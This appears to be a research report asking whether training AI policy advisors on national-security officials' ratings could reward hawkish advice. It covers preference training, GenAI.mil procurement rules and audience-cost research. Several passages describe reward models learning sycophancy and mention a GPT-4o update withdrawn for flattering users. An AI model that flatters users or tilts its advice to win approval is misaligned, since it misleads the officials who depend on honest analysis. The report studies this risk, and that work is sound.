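# Training AI Advisors on the Approval of National-Security Officials: Does It Reward Hawkish Advice?

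## How an AI advisor learns from approval, and how officials' approval can reach it

An AI advisor is a language model that officials use to summarise information, set out options and recommend a course of action. Developers train most such models partly on human approval. People compare the model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more common. In national security, an official who looks weak towards a rival can suffer politically at home, and so may favour tough advice over better advice when judging a model's answers. A model that learned from enough of these judgments would give tough advice more often, to that official and to others. No published study appears to have measured how serving officials rate AI advice, so the case for this effect has to rely on evidence about other people and other tasks.

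Suppose a rival's frigate cuts across a patrol ship's bow in disputed waters and forces the ship to turn. A defence official asks an AI advisor how the government should respond, and the advisor returns two memos. Memo A recommends sending a second warship, resuming the patrol on a closer course and refusing talks until the rival apologises. Memo B recommends keeping the patrol on its old course, protesting over the naval hotline and offering talks on rules for encounters at sea. The official reads both and clicks on A.

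Memo A makes a hawkish recommendation, meaning one that favours military pressure or refusal to compromise. Memo B makes a restrained one, which favours negotiation, delay, compromise or inaction. The click's effect on the advisor depends on how the developer uses it.

### The steps of preference training

An advisor starts as a base model, a neural network that a developer has trained to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. The base model can reproduce a lot of information about navies and memos, but it isn't yet an assistant. Given the official's question, it might continue with three more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

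Next, the developer trains the network to imitate good answers that people have written to sample questions. The model now answers in a usable form, and its answers vary. If asked for a hundred memos about the frigate, it might recommend restraint in sixty and pressure in forty (the numbers are only for illustration). This spread of likely answers, before anyone's ratings have shaped it, is called the base policy.

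Preference training then adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer. The model writes two answers to the same question, a person picks the better one, and the developer stores the question, the winner and the loser. Anyone whose judgments train or select a model in this way is a rater. The official's click on A would create one such record, and the two answers would be a mixed pair, meaning one is hawkish and the other restrained. A preference for hawkish advice can show up mainly in mixed pairs, because a choice between two hawkish memos reveals little about it.

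Raters can't read all the answers a training run produces, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to stand in for them. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score, and training adjusts it until the answer raters preferred in each stored pair tends to score higher than the other. Because it has many thousands of pairs to fit, it mostly learns features that the preferred answers share. If raters keep preferring memos that recommend sending more warships and refusing talks, those features will raise the score. They may also raise the score of a memo that no rater ever saw, about a trade embargo or a border shooting, so a preference learned from a few topics can spread to many.

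In the final step, the advisor writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the advisor's network slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the base policy, because without a limit the advisor tends to drift into odd, badly written text that still scores well. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training pushes the advisor towards high-reward answers against this penalty. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the advisor directly from the stored pairs, but the raters' choices still determine which kinds of answers become more likely.

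None of these steps involves checking whether the advice worked, so the record of the click stays the same whether the frigate backs off the next day or opens fire.

### What the official's click may reward

The official may have chosen Memo A for its recommendation, its tone, or its agreement with the official's own views. If Memo A uses short, flat sentences ("The patrol resumes tomorrow") while Memo B has "might" and "on balance" in every paragraph, the official may be responding to tough tone, meaning confident and resolute wording, which can accompany either kind of recommendation. If the official typed above the question that the government's last two responses to this navy were far too soft, and only Memo A agrees, the click may reward that agreement.

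Two changes to the case distinguish these explanations. The first is to rewrite the memos so that A hedges and B sounds firm, without changing the recommendations. The second is to give the original memos to an official who has said that the priority is to calm things down. The table shows which memo each official would pick if only one of the three factors mattered.

| Comparison | Only tough tone counts | Only the hawkish recommendation counts | Only agreement counts |
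|---|---|---|---|
| Original memos, official who wants a harder line | A | A | A |
| Rewritten memos (A hedges, B is firm), official who wants a harder line | B | A | A |
| Original memos, official who wants to calm things down | A | A | B |

With the original memos and a hard-line official, all three explanations predict the same click. A developer who has only that record can't tell which one is true, and a reward model trained on many such records will probably give some weight to all three.

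Rewarding a resolute tone would make the advisor's prose more resolute without changing what it recommends, though this can mislead an official about how certain the advice is. Rewarding agreement leads to sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users when they should be corrected, so hard-liners would get hawkish memos and conciliatory officials would get restrained ones. Only rewarding the hawkish recommendation itself would make the advice more hawkish for every official, including those who wanted calm.

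Even if every official rewards only agreement with their own views, training can make the advisor generally hawkish when most of the officials are. The reward model's only inputs are the question and the answers, so if officials leave their opinions out of the question, it can't learn a rule like "side with the person asking". Suppose seven in ten raters want a harder line, and each picks the memo that matches their own opinion. Hawkish memos then win seven in ten comparisons with less hawkish ones, and the reward model learns to score hawkish memos higher.

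It is also possible that A was the better memo. A second warship might deter the next near-collision, and the official may know things about the rival navy that the model doesn't. The click is a sign of distortion only if the official would have chosen differently with no domestic political penalty for looking weak. Political scientists have studied that penalty mainly through surveys of the public. A single click can't show whether the penalty changed the official's choice, and collecting thousands more doesn't help if the officials all face the same penalty.

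### What officials use now

The largest documented deployment is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models. The department unveiled it in December 2025 for more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal. On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's assistant, and a government version of Grok from Starshield AI. About 1.7 million people had used the portal by then, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*.

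Most of the advertised work has little to do with cases like the frigate. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists summarising policy documents, drafting contracting materials, generating compliance checklists, and supporting research and planning. Vincent reports that the Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. But Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025) reported that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, also expects AI tools to analyse intelligence.

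Unclassified policy memos can contain recommendations, so GenAI.mil could already be giving this kind of advice. Officials would more likely use a different system during a live naval incident. Oliverio (2026), in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, reports that the Pentagon is developing separate AI for classified networks and combat operations, and that neither Pentagon nor OpenAI officials intend to use the GenAI.mil models for combat. More public information is therefore available about the tools least likely to give advice in a crisis.

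Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop they ran on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered technology and regional experts a hypothetical assistant that could propose military options and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately asked how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to weigh its output against the advice of the human specialists in the room. Like those specialists, the assistant had to win the decision-makers' confidence. The exercise was small and informal and involved no ratings, but it suggests that an advisor's success in such a setting would depend on approval, whether or not anybody collected that approval as data.

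### Thumbs ratings in government tools

Commercial chat products often let users rate answers thumbs up or down, and developers can train on those ratings. OpenAI did so for the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew because the model flattered users. If GenAI.mil worked the same way, officials' ratings would affect the reward almost directly.

The suppliers' public promises are evidence against this, at least for their ordinary products. Google Cloud (2025) states that the department's data on the platform never trains Google's public models. OpenAI promises the same for its "public or commercial models" and adds that the data stays isolated in the government environment. Vought (2025), in the White House budget office memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, also tells agencies to write contracts that permanently prohibit vendors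 from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency inputs and the resulting outputs, unless the agency explicitly consents.

These promises concern models that the public or other customers can use. None of them covers a model that serves only the government. OpenAI describes its product for GenAI.mil as a custom version of ChatGPT, but its announcement doesn't specify whether the customising included further training, or whether officials' use may train later government-only versions. It also doesn't mention ratings. The budget office's memorandum exempts the intelligence agencies, as well as AI acquired as a component of a "National Security System", a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, command of forces and classified information. The exemption covers many of the settings in which an official would ask about the frigate.

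The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, proposed a more detailed contract clause in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would bar contractors from using government data to train or improve language models, and "government data" includes both what officials type and what the system returns. The government would own all feedback, and contractors could not use feedback that includes government data and confidential information to improve the system, except in performing the contract.

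The draft never explicitly mentions ratings, so it is unclear which of these rules covers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down with no text attached. It could count as feedback that contains no government data, which the contractor might be able to use, or as part of the logs and metadata that the draft counts as government data.

The ambiguity matters less for training a reward model, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is of little use without the question and answer it belongs to, and the draft protects both. But the ratings alone could still influence which version of a model a developer keeps. If officials approve of version two's answers more often than version one's, the developer can keep version two without reading any of the memos.

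The same draft gives the government exclusive use of any "custom development", a term that includes models trained or fine-tuned under the contract. An agency could apparently buy an advisor tuned to its own staff's ratings. The ban on reusing government data for other customers would not prevent this and would only keep the effect inside the agency.

The clause is still a draft. GSA replaced the March text with a second draft and, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments on it until 3 August. According to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the second draft keeps the ban on training with government data. The March version defines a contractor as a company that contracts directly with GSA, so it would not by itself govern a contract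 between the Pentagon and OpenAI.

### Former officials and automated judges

An official's preferences could enter a model long before any agency buys it. Developers pay people with specialist knowledge to write example answers and compare outputs, and a retired officer or former defence official is an obvious hire for questions about naval incidents. Such a rater no longer answers to voters or to a minister, but whether the habits of office persist is an empirical question. A retired official might feel freer to choose Memo B, or might still reject it after learning over a thirty-year career that people who write such memos don't get promoted.

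Restrictions on government data would hardly affect this route. GSA's March draft protects material that the government submits to the system or that someone creates for the government. It would not cover a former official's memo comparisons if they were made under a private contract with the developer before any government contract existed. Assessing this route would require knowing who the raters were, what instructions they were given and how many of their comparisons were mixed pairs. OpenAI's announcement of its GenAI.mil product does not identify the raters behind the underlying model or their instructions.

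Who commissions the work would also matter. Chivvis and Kavanagh argue that an assistant from the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies might recommend different actions than one built outside the bureaucracy, and that the agencies with the most money will probably build the most capable systems. Their concern, which they offer as a judgment rather than a measurement, is the balance of influence between departments. In preference training, this implies that defence officials could supply more of the ratings than diplomats because their department pays for the work.

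Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers also use language models as judges. A developer gives the judge a question, two answers and a set of instructions, then trains the advisor on the judge's verdicts. The developer might instruct the judge to pick the more accurate answer, or the one a senior defence official would find more useful. In the second case, no official has to rate anything. The judge would rely on what its training text contains about officials, including memoirs, hearings and newspaper caricatures. If the resulting picture is more hawkish than the officials are, the advisor would learn from the stereotype. A judge can also produce millions of verdicts, so a slight bias in its instructions would be repeated consistently, without the disagreement found among many human raters.

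Government tests come close to this arrangement. Under GSA's March draft, the government could run automated tests of a deployed model against government benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government". It could then share the results with the contractor to support repairs. This would be a documented way for an agency's judgment to reach a developer. The draft doesn't mention the quality or direction of policy advice, but its open-ended wording would allow an agency to test for either.

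### Stored profiles and shared instructions

Approval can also shape an advisor's answers without changing the network. Many chat systems can store notes about a user or an office and insert them before each new question. If the notes record that the official thinks past responses were too soft, that opinion becomes part of the input for every later memo. Researchers have found that stored profiles of this kind can make a model more likely to agree with the user.

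The nearest documented features on GenAI.mil are meant for work rather than personality. MeriTalk reports that the government version of Grok has persistent projects and reusable "playbooks", which the department describes as a way to capture and scale institutional knowledge. It also reports that ChatGPT Mil supports projects and custom GPTs (assistants that a user sets up with standing instructions). A playbook for incident memos could contain only harmless formatting advice, but it could also include a line such as "never open with an offer of talks" because someone senior once disliked a memo that did. Staff would reuse the playbooks that had produced well-received memos and drop the others, so the remaining playbooks would come to reflect what the office approves of.

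A ban on training doesn't prevent this, since no training takes place. Changing vendors might not remove it either. GSA's March draft would require contractors to let agencies export conversation histories and custom knowledge bases in a format that another system can import. This is a sensible protection against dependence on one vendor, but it would also carry an office's accumulated preferences over to the next model.

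### Purchasing decisions

Officials can select a model instead of training it. GenAI.mil now offers models from three suppliers, and an unnamed official says in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that staff can use whichever they prefer for a given task. That official likes Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text. This choice puts weak pressure on models compared with training, because officials can only choose from the models on offer. The pressure is stronger if suppliers respond to those choices. GSA's March draft excludes technical figures such as token counts (a measure of how much text a model handles) from its definition of government data, as long as they reveal nothing about the use, so a supplier could in principle see that use of its product was falling and retrain it in response.

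Agencies make a similar choice on a larger scale when they sign contracts. The budget office's memorandum advises them to seek demonstrations, where practicable, in scenarios close to real working conditions. This is good purchasing practice, but if two suppliers' systems both answered the question about the frigate in a demonstration, the agency's choice between them would be ambiguous in the same ways as the official's click.

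Suppliers may also have to guess what their customer wants. ACT, a trade body for small software firms, objects in *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that GSA's second draft would let the government keep its evaluation methods secret until it moves to terminate a contract. ACT warns that those methods could change with a new administration or because an official was unhappy with a negotiation. ACT has reason to stress the danger because its members would bear the costs, and the evaluations concern truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Even so, a supplier that doesn't know how it will be evaluated has some reason to please whoever it thinks will do the evaluating.

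The purchasing dispute that drew the most attention in 2026 was over how the Pentagon could use AI models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wanted contract terms barring the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. As Vincent recounts, the department then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal district judge ruled the designation and related actions illegal.

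GSA's March draft was similar to the Pentagon's position. It included a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing requests because of their supplier's policies. Crowell & Moring report that the second draft limits the licence to the purposes in each contract.

The dispute is good evidence that a buyer will drop a supplier over how the buyer may use a model, and other developers will have noticed. But because the two sides fought over permitted uses, the dispute is not evidence about how officials judge advice. Nothing in Vincent's account suggests that anyone at the Pentagon objected to a memo Claude had written or found its recommendations too soft.

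## What domestic audiences punish leaders for

The best-known theory of how leaders can lose support at home in a crisis concerns threats they make and then fail to carry out. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders, each of whom can attack, escalate or back down at any moment. A leader who backs down loses support at home, and loses more the longer the public confrontation has lasted. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost.

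Fearon distinguished audience costs from what a leader loses by conceding the disputed issue itself. Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that he treated this loss as the same whether the leader concedes early or late. Audience costs add to that loss. They make a public threat informative, because a leader who didn't mean it would risk humiliation for nothing. They can also lead someone who would have conceded at first to prefer fighting after a week of ultimatums. If both leaders commit themselves this way before either has learned how determined the other is, they can end up at war over something that neither would have fought for at the start.

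Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, sets out a smaller version of the model. Leader B holds a prize worth 1, and Leader A decides whether to demand it under threat of force. If A makes no demand, A gets 0 and B keeps the prize. If A demands it, B can hand it over or resist. If B resists, A must either fight, for a payoff of *w*, or back down, for a payoff of *d*, which represents the reaction at home. The threat is credible if *d* is less than *w*. Suppose *w* is −0.3, counting both the chance of winning and the losses. If *d* is −0.1, A would rather back down than fight, so B can safely resist. If *d* is −0.5, A would fight, so B will give up the prize unless B also thinks it worth a war.

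A leader who never makes a threat gets 0 in this model and incurs no audience cost. The theory is about broken commitments and does not by itself predict that voters will reward hawkish policy in general. If the government had said nothing before the rival's frigate cut across the patrol ship's bow, adopting the restrained Memo B would break no commitment. Memo A could create an audience cost, because the government would be refusing talks until the rival apologises, which may never happen. A leader who worried only about audience costs might well prefer Memo B. The calculation changes if the government had already promised a forceful response to the next incident.

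### Tomz's survey experiments

Audience costs are hard to measure from historical records. Leaders who expect voters to punish an empty threat severely will avoid making one, so the records contain few of the cases where the punishment would have been worst. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, got around this problem by running experiments within opinion surveys, where the researcher decides which leader makes a threat.

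One of these experiments surveyed a representative sample of 1,127 US adults in 2004. Participants read about a country that sent its military to take over a neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in the other the president threatened to act and then did nothing. The invader won in both. Tomz also randomly varied the invader's military power, motives and political system, and whether the invasion would affect the safety and economy of the United States, so that no single detail could drive the result.

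Among participants who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of how the president had handled the situation, compared with 33% of those who read that the president stayed out. The audience cost was therefore 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 22. In other experiments, Tomz found that this cost rose with the level of military escalation before the retreat and varied with the power and interests involved. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that 72% of respondents in Tomz's study attributed their disapproval to the president saying one thing and doing another.

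The 33% figure matters as much for officials' advice as the 16-point gap, because it measures the reaction to restraint when the president has promised nothing. Some of that third may have thought the president looked weak, and others may have wanted to help the invaded country. Tomz's comparison can't separate the two groups, and it didn't include a president who went to war. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, object that without that case we can't tell whether backing down hurts a leader politically more than fighting would. They ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval at every outcome of a crisis, including war. A leader choosing between Memo A and Memo B needs that wider comparison, since the harder line can also end in an unpopular war.

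### Voters who dislike the threat itself

A president who makes an empty threat threatens force and then fails to use it. Voters may dislike either action, and Tomz's 16 points include the reaction to both. A voter who opposed any involvement could disapprove of the threat and would have disapproved just as much if the president had carried it out. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) call the support a leader loses by threatening force at all a belligerence cost. If, hypothetically, 6 of the 16 points came from such voters, only 10 would measure punishment for inconsistency.

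Kertzer and Brutger ran an experiment to separate the costs of inconsistency from the costs of belligerence. Their results suggest that traditional experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the pattern varies considerably by the leader's constituency. Belligerence costs work against the effect this report examines, because they give a leader a domestic reason to avoid hawkish advice.

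Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, make a related criticism of the evidence that voters punish empty threats for damaging the nation's honour. They argue that the scenarios in earlier surveys did not separate this explanation from others. A voter may care little about honour and simply conclude that a president who threatens and then retreats is bad at the job.

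Even voters who care about reputation disagree about what damages it. In *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs*, Brutger and Kertzer (2018) used survey experiments and automated text analysis to study how the public thinks about its country's reputation. Hawks worried about a reputation for inconsistency, while doves were equally concerned about a reputation for belligerence and interventionism. A government that relies on dovish voters could therefore damage its standing by adopting Memo A, and those voters might not see Memo B as weak.

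Levy and colleagues examined the opposite kind of inconsistency, in which a leader promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. If voters dislike broken commitments as such, they should also punish this. In his 1861 inaugural address, for example, Abraham Lincoln declared that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, but that summer he authorised an attack in Virginia.

The researchers divided about 2,200 people into six groups and gave them a scenario much like Tomz's. The president either threatened to send troops or said that the United States would stay out, and then kept or broke that commitment. Two groups also read that new information had prompted the change of course. Respondents punished the president for breaking either commitment, but they punished "backing out" of a threat more than "backing in" to a war. They may have punished the president who backed out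 for appearing weak as well as for being inconsistent, because he had declined to fight. Another possible explanation is sympathy for the invaded country, which got no help when the president backed out.

New information reduced the punishment in both cases, and more so for backing out. Respondents even rewarded a president who dropped a threat and cited new information as the reason. A leader who has already made a threat may therefore be able to drop it with little punishment if the explanation is good enough, which is encouraging for restrained advice given late in a crisis. A memo that supplied the explanation along with the recommendation would be more useful to that leader than Memo B as it stands.

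### How much leaders fear audience costs

Voters who say in a survey that they would punish a leader for an empty threat may still have little influence on a real crisis. Snyder and Borghard reviewed crises since 1945, focusing on the Suez crisis, the Sino-Indian War, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any evidence of audience costs.

Part of their explanation is that leaders rarely make the kind of threat the theory requires. They warn of grave consequences without specifying what they will do, when, or in response to which act. If they later back down, they can claim that the rival's action was not the one they had warned about, or that the response will come later and by other means. After the frigate incident, for example, a government might announce that it "will not tolerate further provocations", which would commit it to very little.

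Snyder and Borghard also argue that voters care more about the substance of a policy than about its consistency with earlier statements. They found no case in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few crises where audience costs played a part, the public was already hawkish and had pressed for the threat. Such a public would resent any retreat, so it is hard to tell whether it objects to the broken promise or to the softer policy.

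Interviews with British politicians suggest that leaders take audience costs seriously. In the summer of 2006, Tomz and three students invited all 646 members of the House of Commons to take part in a study, and 75 agreed. Of these, 47 took a version of the survey experiment that replaced the president with a British prime minister, and said how they thought most voters would react. Of the 27 who read about an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of the 20 who read that the prime minister stayed out. The samples are tiny, but the 44-point gap has a 95% interval of 19 to 66 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

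The interviews and the historical cases can be reconciled. Politicians who expect punishment for empty threats have good reason to keep their threats vague, which would leave historians few broken threats to find. Snyder and Borghard instead prefer the explanation that leaders avoid bluffs mainly because bluffing is imprudent policy. The evidence doesn't settle which motive matters more.

Only three of the 20 MPs (15%) expected most voters to object when a prime minister stood by during a conquest, which counts against the idea that politicians fear looking weak whenever they hold back. But the scenario involved an attack on another country, and MPs might have expected a different reaction to a rival forcing a British patrol ship to change course.

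Snyder and Borghard themselves accept that a hawkish public may punish leaders for weak policies. They think people's concern for national honour is largely independent of whether the leader has made an explicit threat. A government that ignored the frigate could look weak even if it had never promised to respond. They insist that this punishment is distinct from audience costs, so this report calls it the penalty for appearing weak.

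The table applies these distinctions to the frigate. It shows which costs could arise in each case, with no implication about their size.

| Government's earlier statement | Response it adopts | Audience cost | Belligerence cost | Penalty for appearing weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Memo B (restrained) | No | No | Yes |
| None | Memo A (hawkish) | No | Yes | No |
| Threat to send more warships after another incident | Memo B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
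| Threat to send more warships after another incident | Memo A | No | Yes | No |
| Promise to avoid escalation | Memo A | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the penalty for appearing weak favours Memo A over Memo B in every situation where both memos are possible. A general bias towards hawkish advice would therefore have to come mainly from that penalty, which most of the experiments on empty threats were not designed to measure.

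### Hawkish positions and an image of strength

*Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy* (Friedman 2023) provides the most direct evidence that hawkish positions can help a politician who has made no prior commitment. Friedman reasons that voters can't know which crises a president will face, so they judge candidates partly on their policies and partly on whether they seem fit to handle the unexpected.

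A hawkish position may help a candidate seem strong, which Friedman defines as being disposed to promote national interests vigorously and to avoid backing down when challenged. A voter may dislike the policy and still think better of the candidate for supporting it. A leader then has to choose between the policy voters want and the image they admire.

Friedman's first test uses the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys that asks voters where they and the presidential candidates stand on defence spending. In almost every presidential election year since 1980, the median voter wanted spending to stay the same. He analysed 8,480 responses from 1980 to 2008, the years in which the surveys also asked about candidates' personal traits. When voters thought one candidate would spend more on defence than the other, they rated that candidate's leadership 0.34 points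 higher on average, on a four-point scale.

Much of this gap could reflect party loyalty, since Republican voters may both admire a Republican candidate and see that candidate as more hawkish. Friedman therefore controlled for party, ideology, the election year and several other factors, including how closely each candidate's position matched the voter's own. The association remained but was much smaller. An increase of one standard deviation in the perceived difference on defence spending was associated with a change of 0.07 points in the leadership gap, while the same increase in partisanship was associated with a change of 0.51 points. Friedman describes the two effects as "in the same ballpark", although the second is about seven times as large. By rough arithmetic from his figures, the adjusted advantage for a typical perceived difference is little more than 0.1 points, about a third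 of the raw gap.

He also found that voters were more likely to support the candidate who seemed more hawkish on defence spending, again after controlling for their own views on it. He estimated that 49% of this advantage came from seeming to be a stronger leader, but the 95% interval ran from 24% to 242%. A share above 100% would mean that looking strong won hawkish candidates more votes than their positions lost them for other reasons. The data are compatible with strength explaining a quarter of the advantage or all of it, so the 49% figure deserves little weight.

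No other trait had a comparable estimate, which supports the idea that strength is what hawkish positions convey. Friedman's own intervals don't support his stronger claim that no other trait plausibly explains more than 13% of the advantage. They reach 15% for seeming to care about "people like me" and 19% for morality, and the interval for decency is too wide to rule out anything.

Survey data like these can't establish that hawkish positions cause the better ratings. Voters may like a candidate first and then form their other judgments to match. Friedman points out that voters usually adjust their policy views to match those of a candidate they already support, which should make it harder to find a reward for positions they don't share. He also ran an experiment to test the causal claim directly.

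In the spring of 2021, 1,000 eligible US voters each rated two invented presidential candidates. Each profile listed five foreign-policy positions, drawn at random from 52 on 26 issues, such as troops in Afghanistan, sanctions on Russia and relations with Cuba. Friedman also randomised each candidate's party, gender and experience. Voters rated how vigorously the candidate would promote US interests, how likely the candidate was to back down when challenged, and how much they agreed with the candidate's positions.

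Each additional hawkish position raised the candidate's leadership rating by 0.08 points on a four-point scale. Candidates with five hawkish positions scored 0.41 points higher than candidates with five dovish ones, which is more than half a standard deviation. Taking the hawkish side improved the leadership rating on all 26 issues. Participants' agreement with a candidate's positions hardly changed with how hawkish those positions were. Participants rated candidates who would keep troops in Afghanistan 0.20 points higher for strength but tended to agree with them less, though the difference in agreement could easily be chance.

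The pattern held among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and among people who knew a lot or a little about foreign policy. It did not hold for Black respondents, who did not consistently connect hawkishness with strength. Friedman thinks this group, 13% of the sample, was probably too small to reveal the effect.

This experiment is good evidence that hawkish positions cause people to see a politician as strong, but some of the result is close to true by definition. Friedman counts unwillingness to compromise as part of hawkishness, and measures strength partly by asking whether the candidate would back down. He also didn't ask participants how they would vote, so the evidence that looking strong wins votes still comes from the election surveys, where the effect was small compared with that of party loyalty.

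### Kennedy's promise to spend more on defence

Friedman's historical case suggests that politicians believe in the effect, whatever its true size. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a military build-up, although only 22% of voters told Gallup that the country was spending too little on defence. His opponent, Richard Nixon, had been vice-president for eight years and was known for being tough on communism. Kennedy's advisers saw foreign policy as his greatest weakness.

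In memos that Friedman found in the Kennedy archives, they treated foreign policy mostly as a matter of image. The public-opinion analyst George Belknap warned that Nixon might persuade voters that the crucial difference between the candidates was toughness. Arthur Schlesinger had proposed the defence build-up as early as May 1959 to signal fresh and vigorous leadership. Walt Rostow saw that Nixon could not easily match it without repudiating President Eisenhower's efforts to hold down military spending. The pollster Louis Harris was pleased that the issue kept Kennedy on the offensive.

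Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist who advised the campaign on public opinion, told Kennedy to use foreign affairs to show "his knowledge and competence", which a candidate can also do by taking a restrained position. Some advisers may also have thought the build-up was necessary. Kennedy won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, but we can't tell from his victory whether the promise helped him.

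Even so, this case is closer to the problem of AI advice than any of the surveys, because the documents are themselves advice. Political advisers recommended a hawkish position largely because it would help the candidate who received the memo. That was normal for campaign staff, whose job was to get him elected, but it is not what a defence ministry's advisers are supposed to do.

### Why hawks can afford to make peace

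Voters may punish a leader less for looking weak if nobody suspects that leader of weakness. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the old saying that only Nixon could go to China, which holds that a lifelong anti-communist could visit Beijing in 1972 without seeming soft. Their survey experiments found that hawkish leaders have a domestic advantage over dovish ones in beginning reconciliation with an enemy. Voters had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they were more likely to see the hawk as a moderate. The advantage remained even when the attempt failed.

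*To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that leaders know more than voters about a rival's intentions. When a dove proposes talks, voters can't tell whether the situation calls for them or the dove simply likes talking. A hawk would rather confront the rival, so voters tend to conclude that talks proposed by a hawk must be worthwhile. Doves may take hawkish positions to avoid being called soft on security. Goldfien also cites research suggesting that dovish leaders pursue diplomacy with rivals when a comfortable lead in the polls lets them absorb the risk.

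These studies concern reconciliation between long-standing rivals, which is a larger matter than a collision at sea. If the same reasoning applies, a defence minister with a hawkish record could adopt Memo B without losing much support, while one known for favouring negotiation would lose more. The pressure towards hawkish policy would then be greatest on the leaders least inclined to it. A leader's public record would also be a poor guide to how much domestic politics had influenced their decisions, since a dove who chose Memo A might have acted from conviction or from fear of the public's reaction.

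Goldfien argues that the hawk's advantage also depends on elections. In a democracy, the voters who can remove a leader usually know less than the leader does about foreign affairs, so a hawkish reputation helps to reassure them. A ruler whom the public can't remove has less need to reassure it. Insiders who can remove a dictator tend to know a good deal about foreign policy, so they learn little from a hawkish reputation. Doves in such systems are therefore freer to act on their preference for cooperation.

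He supports the argument with two cases, the end of the Cold War under Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and the peace between Israel and Egypt under Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat. In both, an elected hawk reached an agreement with an unelected dove. Reagan and Begin needed their hawkish reputations to win support at home, while Gorbachev and Sadat could make bold offers without facing the same electoral check. The comparison is stronger because the cases differ in many other ways. But both ended in agreement, so they can't show how often elected doves or unelected hawks try to make peace and fail.

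Dictators may still have reason to fear looking weak. Tomz also asked the British MPs whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power after backing down from a military threat. More MPs chose the democratic leader (46%), but 32% chose the dictator and 22% saw no difference. Some pointed out that dictators depend on a strongman image and can't share the blame for failure. The MPs were answering a question about broken threats, while Goldfien is writing about peace initiatives, so both could be right. Elections change the penalty for looking weak but aren't its only source.

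The evidence supports a penalty for elected leaders who appear weak, which depends on their voters' beliefs, their earlier promises and their reputation. Friedman's data come entirely from the United States and mostly concern campaign positions, so the size of the penalty during a naval incident is unknown. Most of the people who would ask an AI advisor about the frigate are appointed officials and serving officers who have never stood for election. Whether a penalty on the politicians above them affects how they rate a memo in private is a separate question.

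## Whether the penalty carries over into an official's rating of advice

Voters can punish a government only for what they see it do. After the frigate incident, they would see a second warship leave port or diplomats open talks, but they wouldn't see whether a defence official clicked on Memo A or Memo B. The official's minister probably wouldn't see that either. The studies of voters therefore can't show whether an official who would be afraid to adopt Memo B in public would also rate it lower in private.

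One simple reason to expect no carry-over is that rating a memo doesn't commit the official to anything. An official could rate Memo B higher because it is the better analysis, then recommend Memo A to the minister for political reasons. The developer would still be training on an honest judgment of quality, unaffected by the politics.

### How political pressure could reach a private rating

The rating may not stay private. If the system logs who rated which memo and when, a journalist could obtain the record or an inquiry could demand it. If the rival rammed a patrol ship a month later, a parliamentary committee might discover that the official had rejected a memo recommending a second warship. Some politicians reportedly anticipate this kind of scrutiny. Heaton, in an article for the University of East Anglia, describes the "Daily Mail test", in which British MPs imagine how a tabloid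 might present a policy before they decide on it.

But fear of an inquiry can lead an official to favour either memo, since a committee investigating a war would look for officials who had rejected talks. Most officials also have little reason to think that anyone will look up one rating among thousands. If officials rated mixed pairs the same way anonymously as under their own names, that would be good evidence against this explanation.

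Habit could affect ratings even if they were guaranteed to stay secret. An official who has spent years learning which recommendations sound serious may find Memo B weak without considering who might see the rating. The Wire China's *America's foreign policy hands talk tough on China* (2025) describes such unwritten rules among Washington's China specialists. They avoid the word "cooperation", echo their counterparts' language of threat, and don't bring up "engagement" if they want to keep their credibility, especially with members of Congress.

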